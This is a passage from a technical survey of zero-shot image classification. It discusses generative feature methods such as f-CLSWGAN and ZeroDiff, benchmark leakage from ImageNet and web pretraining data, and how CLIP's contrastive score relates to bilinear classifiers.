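The random numbers produce variation within a class, such as differences in pose and lighting. At test time the system uses only the classifier. Adding another class means generating features for it and retraining the classifier, whereas a bilinear score needs only the new class vector.

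### The losses of f-CLSWGAN

An early version of the method, f-CLSWGAN, is still a common baseline. Xian, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning*, built it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A discriminator D scores a feature vector paired with a class vector. Its training raises the scores of real pairs relative to generated ones, while the generator's training raises the scores of generated pairs. With E for an average, the loss is

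L_WGAN = E[D(x, a)] − E[D(x̃, a)] − λE[(‖∇D(x̂, a)‖ − 1)²]

The first two terms measure how much higher D scores the real features than the generated ones. The third, with λ = 10, keeps the slope of D close to 1 at points x̂ between real and generated features. Without it, D could increase the difference just by scaling up all its scores. With a slope of at most 1, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance the generated points would have to move to match the real ones.

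Suppose a class has real features of 1 and 3, and the generator always returns 2. This minimizes squared error, because 2 is the class average. But the discriminator D(x) = |x − 2| scores the real features 1 and the generated ones 0. To remove this difference, the generator has to produce both values. The adversarial loss therefore rewards variation within a class, which SAE's decoder could not learn.

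A second loss makes the features useful for classification:

L_CLS = −E[log P(y | x̃)]

P comes from a softmax classifier already trained on real features of the seen classes, so L_CLS penalises generated horse features that the classifier would not label as a horse. The discriminator maximises L_WGAN, and the generator minimises L_WGAN + βL_CLS with β = 0.01.

Xian and colleagues also tried generating whole images from sentences and extracting features from those. On CUB this gave an H of 31.9%, compared with 45.1% for ALE with no artificial data and 54.0% for generating features directly. The generated images often looked like birds but lacked the details that distinguish species.

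### The effect on seen-class bias

Generated zebra features serve as the negative examples that the horse classifier otherwise lacks and as positive examples for a zebra classifier. The table gives results in per cent, all obtained with attributes and the same ResNet features.

| Dataset | Method | C | U | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | ALE | 59.9 | 16.8 | 76.1 | 27.5 |
| AWA1 | ALE with artificial features | 68.2 | 47.6 | 57.2 | 52.0 |
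| AWA1 | Softmax with artificial features | 68.2 | 57.9 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| CUB | ALE | 54.9 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| CUB | ALE with artificial features | 61.5 | 40.2 | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| CUB | Softmax with artificial features | 57.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 | 49.7 |
| SUN | ALE | 58.1 | 21.8 | 33.1 | 26.3 |
| SUN | ALE with artificial features | 62.1 | 41.3 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| SUN | Softmax with artificial features | 60.8 | 42.6 | 36.6 | 39.4 |

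On AWA1, the softmax classifier's U was 41 points higher than ALE's, but its conventional accuracy was only 8 points higher. Adding the seen classes as possible answers lowered accuracy on unseen classes by 43 points for ALE and by 10 points for the softmax classifier. Most of the gain in H therefore came from weaker bias toward seen classes.

Calibrated stacking, which subtracts a constant from the scores of seen classes, can provide much of the same gain as generating features. In experiments on CUB by Le Cacheux and colleagues, it closed about two thirds of the gap between ALE's uncorrected H (the harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy) and f-CLSWGAN's 49.7%.

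Generating features also does little to make up for poor class vectors. On the ImageNet classes within two steps of a training class, where only word vectors were available, f-CLSWGAN's conventional accuracy was 10.0%, against 9.3% for SYNC. In the generalised test its accuracy was 4.4%, twice ALE's 2.2%.

### The number of artificial examples

Generating more artificial feature vectors for a class gives a better description of it. On CUB, accuracy on unseen classes rose from 28.2% with one vector per class to 56.5% with 100.

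In the generalised test, the number also shifts the balance between U and S. A classifier that learns correct probabilities from its training set gives

P(c | x) ∝ n_c p(x | c)

where n_c is the number of training examples of class c and p(x | c) is how common the features x are within that class. Suppose a photograph's features are three times as common among horses as among artificial zebras. With equal numbers of examples, the probability of zebra is 1/4. With four times as many zebras, it is 4/7, and the answer changes. Multiplying the number of artificial examples by k has the same effect as calibrated stacking with γ = log k. A linear softmax classifier follows this rule only approximately.

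Most methods generate many more examples per unseen class than a seen class has real images. *Few-Shot Inspired Generative Zero-Shot Learning* lists methods that generate 2,400 to 5,000 examples per unseen class on AWA2, where a seen class averages 588 real training images. They generate 200 to 700 on CUB, where the average is 47, and 80 to 600 on SUN, where it is 16.

This helps explain why U is often higher than S on SUN, the reverse of the usual bias. The other reason is that a photograph of a seen scene can be confused with 644 other seen classes, while one of an unseen scene can be confused with only 71 other unseen classes. Even ALE, which is strongly biased towards seen classes, had an S well below its conventional accuracy on SUN. U can rise well above S once artificial examples weaken the bias, but this doesn't mean that the model has learned the unseen scenes better. With only 15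 artificial examples per class, the few-shot-inspired method had U = 42.5% and S = 49.9% on SUN, though it also used different image features.

### What the generator inherits

The generator trains only on seen classes, so its output contains no information beyond the seen-class images and the class vectors. If the horse and the unseen donkey have the same class vector, the artificial donkey features have the same distribution as the artificial horse features. The classifier then cannot separate the two classes, and the artificial donkey features can also lower its accuracy on real horses. A generator that has learned "tail" from horses and zebras will give pigs the wrong kind of tail.

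The generator is also still limited by the span of the seen class vectors. Gradient descent does not change its first-layer weights along any direction perpendicular to every seen class vector, so they keep their random starting values there, as in a ranking method that starts from random weights. If horses and tigers were the only seen classes, the zebra's black-and-white colouring would therefore change the artificial features arbitrarily. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, can change these weights, but the training data still do not determine what they should be.

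Two experiments support this reasoning. In the first, Xian and colleagues trained a classifier only on features that f-CLSWGAN generated for seen classes, then tested it on real images of those classes. It performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on real features. The generator therefore reproduces the features of its training classes well, which suggests that the larger errors on unseen classes come from the transfer to new classes.

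The second uses a generator directly as a classifier. DiffusionZSL adds noise to an image's features, uses the generator to restore them with each class vector in turn, and chooses the class with the smallest error. In *ZeroDiff++*, Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026) measured its conventional accuracy on AWA2 at 76.4%, but its U was only 6.4%, with S = 70.7%. The generator usually restored images of unseen classes better with a seen class's vector than with the correct one. A classifier trained on artificial examples avoids much of this bias toward seen classes, but it depends on the same kind of generator.

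### Discriminator scores as a measure

Ye and colleagues also look for the problem in the discriminator of f-VAEGAN, a model that combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder. They compare the scores of real features, each paired with the correct class vector:

Δˢ = average D on training images − average D on held-out images of seen classes

Δᵘ = average D on training images − average D on images of unseen classes

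If the three averages are 5 for training images, 4 for held-out images and 1 for unseen classes, then Δˢ = 1 and Δᵘ = 4. A large difference means the discriminator rates real images as poor matches for their own class vectors. Both differences grew during training and were larger with smaller training sets. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "spurious" links between features and class vectors.

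Part of this is ordinary overfitting, because Δᵘ includes whatever the discriminator memorised about its training images. The difference Δᵘ − Δˢ, which is 3 in the example, would better isolate the effect of changing classes. The scores are also indirect evidence about the artificial features, because the discriminator is not used in the second stage. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measure less significant for unseen classes.

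### ZeroDiff and noisy training data

ZeroDiff, which Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroDiff*, built on f-VAEGAN, tries to prevent this memorisation. It uses diffusion, which trains a model to remove noise that has been added to data. If v₀ is an image's feature vector and ε is random noise, the noisy version at step t is

v_t = √ᾱ_t v₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t falls toward 0 over four steps. Each image can produce any number of noisy versions, which are harder to memorise than a single clean one. The generator receives v_t, the step t, the class vector and random numbers, and returns a clean feature vector. For an unseen class, it starts from pure noise.

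It also receives a second description of each image, from a network trained to group images of the same class and separate them from others. In this description, white, red and grey foxes form separate groups, although AWA2 gives all foxes the same class vector. Another generator produces the second description for unseen classes. Three discriminators check the generated features against the class vector, the denoising process and the second description, and an extra loss keeps their estimates of the Wasserstein distance similar.

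Adding the second description and the two extra discriminators raised H from 67.0% to 81.4% on AWA2, from 78.5% to 81.6% on CUB, and from 57.8% to 59.8% on SUN.

The 2026 paper adds a proof that noise reduces discriminator overfitting. Adding noise multiplies the Wasserstein distance between training and held-out features by at most √ᾱ_t, so when ᾱ_t = 0.25, the upper limit on the difference between the discriminator's average scores for the two sets halves. But the same calculation applies to real and generated features, so noise also shrinks the difference that the discriminator is supposed to detect. The proof also covers only images from seen classes, so it gives no guarantee for unseen ones.

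### The contribution of visual features

ZeroDiff scores far higher than f-CLSWGAN originally did, but much of the difference does not come from the generator. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-101 on images of the seen classes and reran f-CLSWGAN on the new features. For CUB, all three rows of the table use class vectors derived from sentences. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Method | U | S | H |
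|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | f-CLSWGAN, original | 50.3 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| CUB | f-CLSWGAN, newer features | 76.4 | 83.3 | 79.7 |
| CUB | ZeroDiff, newer features | 80.0 | 83.2 | 81.6 |
| SUN | f-CLSWGAN, original | 42.6 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| SUN | f-CLSWGAN, newer features | 63.8 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| SUN | ZeroDiff, newer features | 63.0 | 56.9 | 59.8 |
| AWA1 | f-CLSWGAN, original | 57.9 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
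| AWA2 | f-CLSWGAN, newer features | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| AWA2 | ZeroDiff, newer features | 74.7 | 89.3 | 81.4 |

ZeroDiff's H is 27.6 points higher than the original f-CLSWGAN's on CUB and 20.4 points higher on SUN. The rerun accounts for 25.7 of those points on CUB and 20.1 on SUN. ZeroDiff itself makes a large difference only on the animals, where it adds 14.5 points.

The rerun may differ from the original in more than its features. *f-VAEGAN-D2* (Xian, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) offers a cleaner comparison, testing one model with and without fine-tuning on seen classes. On CUB, fine-tuning raised U and S by about 15 points each and H from 53.6% to 68.9%. Training on general photographs does little to make a network detect a wing bar, while training on 150 bird species probably teaches it details that also distinguish the other 50. On AWA2, H rose only from 63.5% to 65.2%, entirely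 because S rose.

Fine-tuning added only 1.8 points to H on SUN, so it probably doesn't explain the whole 20-point gain there. A change of class vectors may also have contributed. The 2024 paper describes SUN's class vectors as derived from text, while the 2026 paper describes them as the usual 102 attributes, yet both report the same figures for f-CLSWGAN.

By comparison, the type of generator matters little. On CUB without fine-tuning, conventional accuracy was 59.1% with a GAN, 58.4% with a variational autoencoder and 61.0% with both.

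### Learning from unlabelled images of unseen classes

The transductive version of f-VAEGAN adds a second discriminator, which compares generated features for unseen classes with unlabelled real ones. This discriminator does not receive class vectors, so it can only check whether the two sets of features look alike overall. It could detect generated pig features that wrongly included a horse's tail. But if the generator swapped the features of pigs and hippopotamuses, the overall set would look the same, and only the link it learned from seen classes between class vectors and features could prevent the error.

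ZeroDiff++ uses unlabelled images more directly. A zero-shot classifier first assigns each test image of an unseen class to one of the unseen classes. The method then uses these provisional labels in two steps:

1. It adapts the generator by adding noise to the test images' features and training it to restore them, given the provisional class vector. It does the same with seen-class images so that the generator does not forget them.
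2. It builds artificial examples from the test images. It adds noise to each image's features, has the generator restore them, and trains the final classifier on the results with their provisional labels.

The classifier is then tested on the same images. Training does not use the correct labels, but the method is in effect transductive. It also needs to know in advance which images show unseen classes, which is hard to determine in the generalised test.

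The next table compares methods with and without such images, in per cent. Both f-VAEGAN rows use the fine-tuned features of 2019.

| Method | Unlabelled images | AWA2 U | AWA2 S | AWA2 H | SUN U | SUN S | SUN H | CUB U | CUB S | CUB H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-VAEGAN | no | 57.1 | 76.1 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 37.8 | 43.1 | 63.2 | 75.6 | 68.9 |
| f-VAEGAN-D2 | yes | 86.3 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 54.2 | 41.8 | 47.2 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
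| ZeroDiff | no | 74.7 | 89.3 | 81.4 | 63.0 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 81.6 |
| ZeroDiff++ | yes | 90.7 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 85.4 |

On AWA2, the 2019 transductive model beats the inductive ZeroDiff by 6 points. ZeroDiff++ beats ZeroDiff by 11 points but the 2019 model by only 5.

An ablation shows how much ZeroDiff++ gains from the test images.

| Source of artificial examples | Generator adapted | AWA2 C | AWA2 U | AWA2 S | AWA2 H | CUB H | SUN H |
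|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | no | 85.5 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| Pure noise | yes | 81.1 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 73.3 | 81.4 | 61.8 |
| Test images | no | 92.9 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 69.5 |
| Test images | yes | 93.5 | 90.7 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 85.8 | 70.8 |

Using test images in both steps raised H by 18.5 points on AWA2, 5.2 on CUB and 10.8 on SUN. Each gain is larger than ZeroDiff++'s lead over ZeroDiff, so the test images can account for the whole improvement. Adapting the generator alone had little effect on H, so nearly all of the gain comes from building examples out of the test images. S also rose on AWA2, from 77.5% to 93.9%, probably because the artificial examples now lay where the real unseen classes are and overlapped less with the seen classes.

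Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to mixing real and generated features in the right proportion. Another of their experiments suggests that the second description of each image contributed. With the test images' own descriptions, H on AWA2 stayed between 91.2% and 91.9% at all four noise levels. At the highest level, where noise hides almost everything in the visual features, H was still 91.3%, compared with 72.5% with generated descriptions. Most of the useful information must therefore have come from the real descriptions.

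### Training on a tenth of the images

Ye and colleagues also retrained the models on a random 10% of each seen class's images. The table gives H in per cent.

| Method | AWA2, all | AWA2, 10% | CUB, all | CUB, 10% | SUN, all | SUN, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-CLSWGAN | 66.9 | 35.7 | 79.7 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 29.3 |
| f-VAEGAN | 66.4 | 54.4 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 | 27.8 |
| ZeroDiff | 81.4 | 77.0 | 81.6 | 76.1 | 59.8 | 33.3 |
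| ZeroDiff++ | 92.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 69.6 | 41.0 |

ZeroDiff lost much less than the older models on AWA2, which supports the idea that noisy training data limit memorisation. On CUB, it lost about as much as f-VAEGAN. On SUN, where a tenth of the data is one or two photographs per class, every method lost at least 26 points.

A tenth of AWA2's training set still has about 59 images per seen class, more than the full CUB training set has per class. But f-CLSWGAN's H on this subset was less than half its H on full CUB, so the number of images per class cannot be the only cause of the low score. The generator may also overfit more easily on AWA2 because there are only 40 seen classes, compared with 150 in CUB.

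ZeroDiff++ lost almost no accuracy on AWA2 when the labelled images were cut to about 2,350, but it could still learn from the unlabelled test images, which outnumbered the labelled ones by more than three to one. Small differences in these experiments should also be treated with caution, because f-VAEGAN's conventional accuracy was higher with 30% of the AWA2 images (81.2%) than with all of them (75.8%).

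### Methods that generate few examples

Generating thousands of examples per class takes computing time. *Few-Shot Inspired Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) generates 90 per unseen class on AWA2, 15 on SUN and 10 on CUB, without training a generator network. It describes each unseen class as a weighted mix of seen classes and applies the same weights to their images:

α = the weights that minimise ‖a_u − Aα‖² + λ‖α‖²

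μ_u = Mα

In this formula, the columns of A are the vectors of the seen classes, and the columns of M are the average visual features of those classes. The result, μ_u, is an artificial feature vector for the unseen class. Different values of λ give different vectors, which are meant to represent subgroups of the class, such as horses whose hooves are hidden.

λ lies between 1 and 1.02, so the contribution of each independent direction of A to α varies by less than 2%, and the examples generated for a class are nearly copies of a single average. They also don't depend on any part of the class vector outside the span of the seen classes' vectors.

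These few examples alone are not enough to remove the bias. On AWA2, a version that relied on them had U = 8.8% and S = 93.3%. The full method therefore also changes the loss. For a training image of a seen class, an unseen class with score c normally adds −log(1 − c) to the loss. The method uses −log(1 − cs) instead, where s is the similarity between the two classes. The similarities to all classes add up to 1, so most are small. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.05, the penalty falls from 2.30 to 0.05, so training hardly discourages high scores for unseen classes. The new loss raised U to 67.6% and lowered S to 82.3%.

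The few-shot-inspired method reaches an H of 74.2% on AWA2, slightly above the 73.8% of RE-GZSL, which generates 5,000 examples per class. On CUB, it reaches 69.1% with 10 examples, against 67.0% for RE-GZSL with 400. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the number of examples, because the methods also differ in their training losses. Image features matter too, and the few-shot-inspired method uses a vision transformer, while the f-CLSWGAN and f-VAEGAN figures in the same comparison come from the original ResNet features.

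## Whether the unseen classes are truly unseen

Better visual features account for much of the progress in zero-shot accuracy, and those features come from networks trained on other collections of photographs. If such a collection includes the test classes, only the last part of the system has never had examples of them. "Unseen" can therefore mean at least three things, from the weakest to the strictest:

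- **Unseen in the final stage:** the stage that links visual features to class vectors uses no labelled images of the class.
- **Unseen in pretraining:** the network that computes the visual features also trained without labelled images of the class.
- **Unseen anywhere:** no stage of training used any image of the class, labelled or not.

A transductive method can satisfy the first two meanings but not the strictest, because it trains on unlabelled images of the unseen classes. Captions are a borderline case, because a photograph captioned "zebras at the river" has no class label but still connects the word to the animal.

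### The overlap with ImageNet

Xian and colleagues checked the test classes of the standard datasets against the 1,000 ImageNet classes used to pretrain ResNet. The ImageNet classes included six of AWA1's ten test classes (chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus) and seven of aPY's 12 (zebra, wolf, mug and four others). The clean split used for most results since 2017 replaces these classes with others. The table gives the conventional accuracy on each split, averaged over the 13 methods they tested with the same ResNet features.

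| Dataset | Old test classes in ImageNet's 1,000 | Old split (%) | Clean split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | 6 of 10 | 69.8 | 53.3 |
| AWA2 | 6 of 10 | 69.3 | 53.0 |
| SUN | 6 of 72 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| CUB | 1 of 50 | 45.3 | 44.5 |
| aPY | 7 of 12 | 31.4 | 32.0 |

Accuracy on CUB and SUN changed little because few of their unseen classes overlapped with the pretraining data. In CUB, only the indigo bunting did, and one class in 50 can change per-class accuracy by at most 2 points. In AWA1, the overlapping classes make up 60% of the score.

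The new split also changed the methods' ranking. On AWA1, SAE lost first place, while SSE, which describes images and classes as mixtures of seen classes, rose from ninth to third. On aPY, SYNC fell from second to twelfth. Some methods had evidently gained more than others from features that already separated the test classes.

The aPY average is harder to explain, because nine of the 13 methods did better on the clean split even though more than half of the old test classes overlapped with ImageNet. The two splits have different test classes, so the change in accuracy reflects both the removal of the overlap and how hard the new classes are. The new aPY classes may be easier. The same caution applies to AWA1, although Xian and colleagues noticed that every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others.

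Other pretraining data can cause the same problem. SYNC's original accuracy of 62.8% on SUN came from a network pretrained on Places, a collection of scene photographs that includes SUN's test classes. With ResNet features from ImageNet, it scored 59.1% on the old split.

Even the clean split removes only classes that match by name. Horse is one of its unseen animals, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. The split also moved the six overlapping animals to the seen side, so the network was pretrained on labelled examples of some seen classes but, at least by name, no unseen ones. This may widen the gap between seen and unseen accuracy in the generalised test, whatever zero-shot method is used.

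### Training without outside data

Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning*, propose a stricter test called zero-shot learning from scratch, in which no part of the model may learn from data outside the dataset's training split. They argue that pretrained features make it hard to tell which learning principles help a model handle new classes, because the results depend so much on the choice of network and pretraining data.

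They trained small image encoders on the seen classes and then froze them. A second network learned to map class vectors into the encoder's feature space, and they matched each test image to the nearest class in that space. The table compares some of their conventional accuracies with ALE's on the clean splits, in per cent.

| How the image encoder was trained | CUB | AWA2 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
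| From scratch, to reconstruct images (variational autoencoder) | 12.1 | 29.2 | 14.6 |
| From scratch, to predict class labels | 30.5 | 46.5 | 33.0 |
| The same, and to predict attributes from small patches | 34.9 | 52.8 | 36.9 |
| From scratch, highest of all versions | 40.1 | 52.8 | 43.1 |
| On ImageNet (ResNet-101), with ALE | 54.9 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Random guessing | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

The best models trained from scratch scored 10 to 15 points below ALE but far above chance, so a large part of the transfer does not depend on outside photographs. The gap overstates the benefit of pretraining, since the ResNet-101 used with ALE is also a much larger network. But choosing the highest of several dozen test results inflates the scores for training from scratch.

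Encoders trained to reconstruct images did worst on all three datasets. Sylvain and colleagues suggest that reconstruction makes a network represent every pixel, including the background. Across their models on CUB, accuracy rose with how well a simple classifier could locate bird parts from the encoder's features (a correlation of 0.73), but the reconstruction models did not follow this pattern. Training the reconstruction models to predict attributes or labels from patches usually improved part detection but did not consistently raise zero-shot accuracy.

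Even in this test, the unseen species in CUB are not unseen in the strictest sense, because their attributes come from photographs of those species.

### Flaws in the ImageNet tests

The large ImageNet tests train on the 1,000 pretraining classes and test on others, but *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi, 2019) found several problems with treating the test classes as unseen. The roughly 1,500 classes usually described as within two steps of a training class are in fact direct parents or children of one in WordNet. For example, "vulture" is a training class and "cathartid", the family of American vultures, is a test class. Photographs of American vultures may well have been in the training data, labeled "vulture".

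The tests also treat a class and its parent as separate answers. A model that labels a cathartid "raptor" is right, but the test marks it wrong. A model that labels a raptor "cathartid" may be right or wrong, depending on the bird. A graph network that passes information between classes along WordNet's links had a reported accuracy of 21.8%. Counting parent classes as correct raises this to 27.8%, and counting child classes too gives an upper limit of 40.4%.

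The effect is larger in the generalised test, where ESZSL's reported accuracy was 1.9% but its true accuracy is between 16.0% and 41.1%. Some of the answers that look like seen-class bias on ImageNet are therefore correct, such as "vulture" for a cathartid.

Class names cause further errors. "Cairn" can mean a heap of stones or a breed of dog, and both classes have the same word vector. About a third of the words used as class names occur fewer than 50 times in Wikipedia, too few to give a reliable vector. When Hascoet and colleagues grouped test classes by how common their names were, ESZSL's accuracy rose with name frequency (correlation 0.89).

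A model can also do well on the test without combining features of different classes. Suppose the seen classes are horse and television, and the unseen ones are zebra and laptop. A classifier can answer "zebra" whenever it detects a horse and "laptop" whenever it detects a television, without learning anything about stripes. Hascoet and colleagues applied this shortcut to ImageNet by giving each test class the vector of its nearest training class in WordNet. The shortcut reached 20.3%, while the published result for SYNC was 9.3%. Their own run of ESZSL on word vectors, which is a fairer comparison, reached 14.7%. The shortcut uses some semantic knowledge, because WordNet supplies the nearest class.

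They predict when the shortcut will work with the ratio

r(c) = distance from c to the nearest training class / distance from c to the nearest other test class

averaged over the test classes. In the example, zebra is two steps from horse and four from laptop, so the ratio is 0.5. The ImageNet test has a ratio of 0.55, which means that its classes tend to be much closer to a training class than to one another.

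Hascoet and colleagues then built a test of 500 classes with as high a ratio as possible and no overlapping categories. The shortcut's accuracy fell to 1.2%, as expected, since they had chosen the classes to make it fail. ESZSL reached 13.5% and the best graph network 14.1%, while random guessing would be right only 0.2% of the time. Zero-shot methods can therefore do more than replace each unseen class with its nearest relative. But the graph network's large lead on the old test nearly disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from exploiting close relatives.

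### How often a class appears in web data

Models such as CLIP train on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, so checking class names against a list of 1,000 is no longer enough. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) instead counted how often each test concept appears in the training data.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. It searched the training captions for each concept's name, used an image-tagging model to search the training images for the concept, and counted only the image-caption pairs in which both matched. It compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on four datasets, and ran a similar study of 24 image generators.

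Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ α + β log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about β percentage points. The table gives average classification accuracy, in per cent, for models with the same architecture.

| Pretraining data | Image–text pairs | No matches | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
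| CC-3M | 3 million | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 12 million | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 15 million | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

With LAION-400M, going from fewer than ten matching pairs to several thousand added 19 points, about 6 per tenfold increase. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's accuracy comes largely from having the test concepts in its training data, and so does not amount to zero-shot generalisation.

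Removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets lowered overall accuracy, but models still did better on common concepts. Near copies of test images in the training data are therefore not the only reason for the trend. The trend also held for a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

A third explanation is that rare concepts are harder to recognise. Many are bird species or aircraft variants, which closely resemble many of the other possible answers, while common concepts include everyday objects. Neither control addresses this, because both keep the same test classes. A more direct test would remove every image and caption of some classes from the training data, retrain the model and measure how far accuracy on those classes falls.

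The same problem affects *Let It Wag!*, a test set that Udandarao and colleagues built from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M got 67.0% right on ImageNet and 39.1% on this set. The best of the 40 models they tested scored 83.4% and 71.9%, a much smaller difference. Without a supervised classifier for the same 290 classes, one cannot tell how much of the difference comes from rarity.

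The table also contains evidence of real transfer. For concepts with one to ten matches, accuracy was 25.6% with CC-12M and 52.1% with LAION-400M. The larger dataset had no more examples of these concepts, so most of the gain probably came from training on other concepts.

The accuracy of 51.8% on concepts with no matches in LAION-400M does not establish that CLIP can recognise a class it has never had an image of, because the dataset may still contain images of these concepts. Udandarao and colleagues set the image tagger to avoid false matches, even though this meant missing some real ones, and left these concepts out of their main analysis because the counts are unreliable. A photograph of a tropical kingbird captioned "morning in the garden" would also count as no match.

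### New combinations of familiar objects

Two follow-up studies tested whether CLIP can handle new combinations of objects, with different results.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) picked out examples from two collections of captioned photographs whose objects all occur in the training data but never all together. When searching for the photograph that fits a caption, CLIP did about as well on these examples as on familiar combinations. It did slightly worse on them when searching for the caption that fits a photograph.

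The frequencies of the individual objects predicted success in both cases, which suggests that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them. Wiedemer and colleagues combined the frequencies with a geometric mean, so objects with 10,000 and 100 occurrences have a combined frequency of 1,000, and a single rare object lowers the figure considerably. But the test is fairly lenient. A search counts as successful if the right item is among the top ten results, and recognising one distinctive object may be enough to achieve that. A group of three objects also counts as new even if every pair of them has occurred together.

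Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a larger effect. They measured how strongly two words go together in captions with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [p(both words) / (p(first) × p(second))]

PMI divides by the words' separate frequencies, so a pair does not score low merely because its words are rare. The researchers then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet class with another object, and tested how well a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the class. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A much larger model reduced the difference by only about a point.

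The image generator might also lower accuracy on unusual pairs by drawing them less clearly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The difference was still 10 points, with a weaker correlation of 0.75.

Both results can be true. The photographs in the first study show objects that people do find together, even if no training example included them all. The second study includes pairs that rarely belong together, and requires the right class to rank first among 1,000. CLIP seems able to recognise familiar objects in new but plausible combinations, but less able to do so when what appears with an object suggests a different class. Neither study tests the zebra case, in which familiar attributes combine into a new class of object.

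### The looser meaning of zero-shot

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, applies "zero-shot" to unseen datasets, a broader use than the usual one of unseen object categories. It does not claim that its test classes are unseen in the strict sense. The paper presents testing on unseen datasets as a way to approximate how well a model performs new tasks, an aim it traces to Larochelle and colleagues' 2008 work on zero-data learning.

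CLIP's training data make it unlikely that common classes are unseen in the strict sense. Its 400 million image-text pairs came from a search for text containing any of 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs kept for each query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the names of all WordNet concepts. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, so the search covered all of them.

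There is a good case for the looser definition. Someone who needs a classifier for a new set of photographs mainly wants to avoid labelling them, and CLIP makes that possible whether or not the web contains pictures of the classes. Training on a dataset also lets a model learn peculiarities, such as typical backgrounds, that may not help elsewhere, and a model that has never trained on the dataset cannot gain from them in the same way. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that on general collections such as CIFAR-10, their test mostly measures how well a model copes with a different kind of image rather than whether it can learn a new task.

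The looser definition is less suited to the problem that motivated zero-shot learning, which is recognising a class with no available images. High accuracy on horses and dolphins does not show how well CLIP would recognise a newly discovered species with no photos online. "Zero-shot transfer to a new dataset" describes what such tests measure more accurately.

The difference in meaning also affects comparisons between methods. CLIP's accuracy was 77.7% and CADA-VAE's was 55.8% on AWA2's unseen classes in the generalised test. CADA-VAE used a network pretrained without those class names, while CLIP's training data almost certainly included captioned pictures of most of the animals. The 22-point difference therefore combines the effects of a better method and of training on examples of the classes.

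## Unseen classes in vision-language models such as CLIP

CLIP uses sentences in place of attribute vectors. To add a zebra class, a user writes "a photo of a zebra", and a text encoder turns the sentence into classifier weights. Most classes in the standard tests probably occur in CLIP's training captions, so they are unseen only in a loose sense. A gap between seen and unseen classes still appears when CLIP is trained further on some classes and tested on others.

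### From a sentence to a classifier

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder train together on captioned images. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, and the model learns which caption belongs to which image. If x_i is the vector of image i and t_j is the vector of caption j, their score is

s_ij = τ cos(x_i, t_j)

where τ is a learned scale. The contrastive loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)) + log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji))]

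The first term is small when each image scores highest with its own caption, and the second when each caption scores highest with its own image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so training compared each image with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

The scale τ determines how much a small difference in similarity changes the probabilities. Suppose a zebra photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to a caption about a zebra and 0.25 to a caption about a horse. At the starting value of τ, about 14, the zebra caption gets a probability of 67%. At the largest value allowed in training, 100, it gets 99.3%.

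The score is closely related to the bilinear score of ALE and DeViSE. Each CLIP encoder ends in a linear map, W_I for images and W_T for text. If h and g are the vectors that enter these maps, the dot product of the results is

(W_Iᵀh) · (W_Tᵀg) = hᵀ(W_I W_Tᵀ)g

This is the bilinear score with W = W_I W_Tᵀ and g as the class vector. CLIP then divides this score by the lengths of both mapped vectors, so a class doesn't score higher merely because its vector is long.

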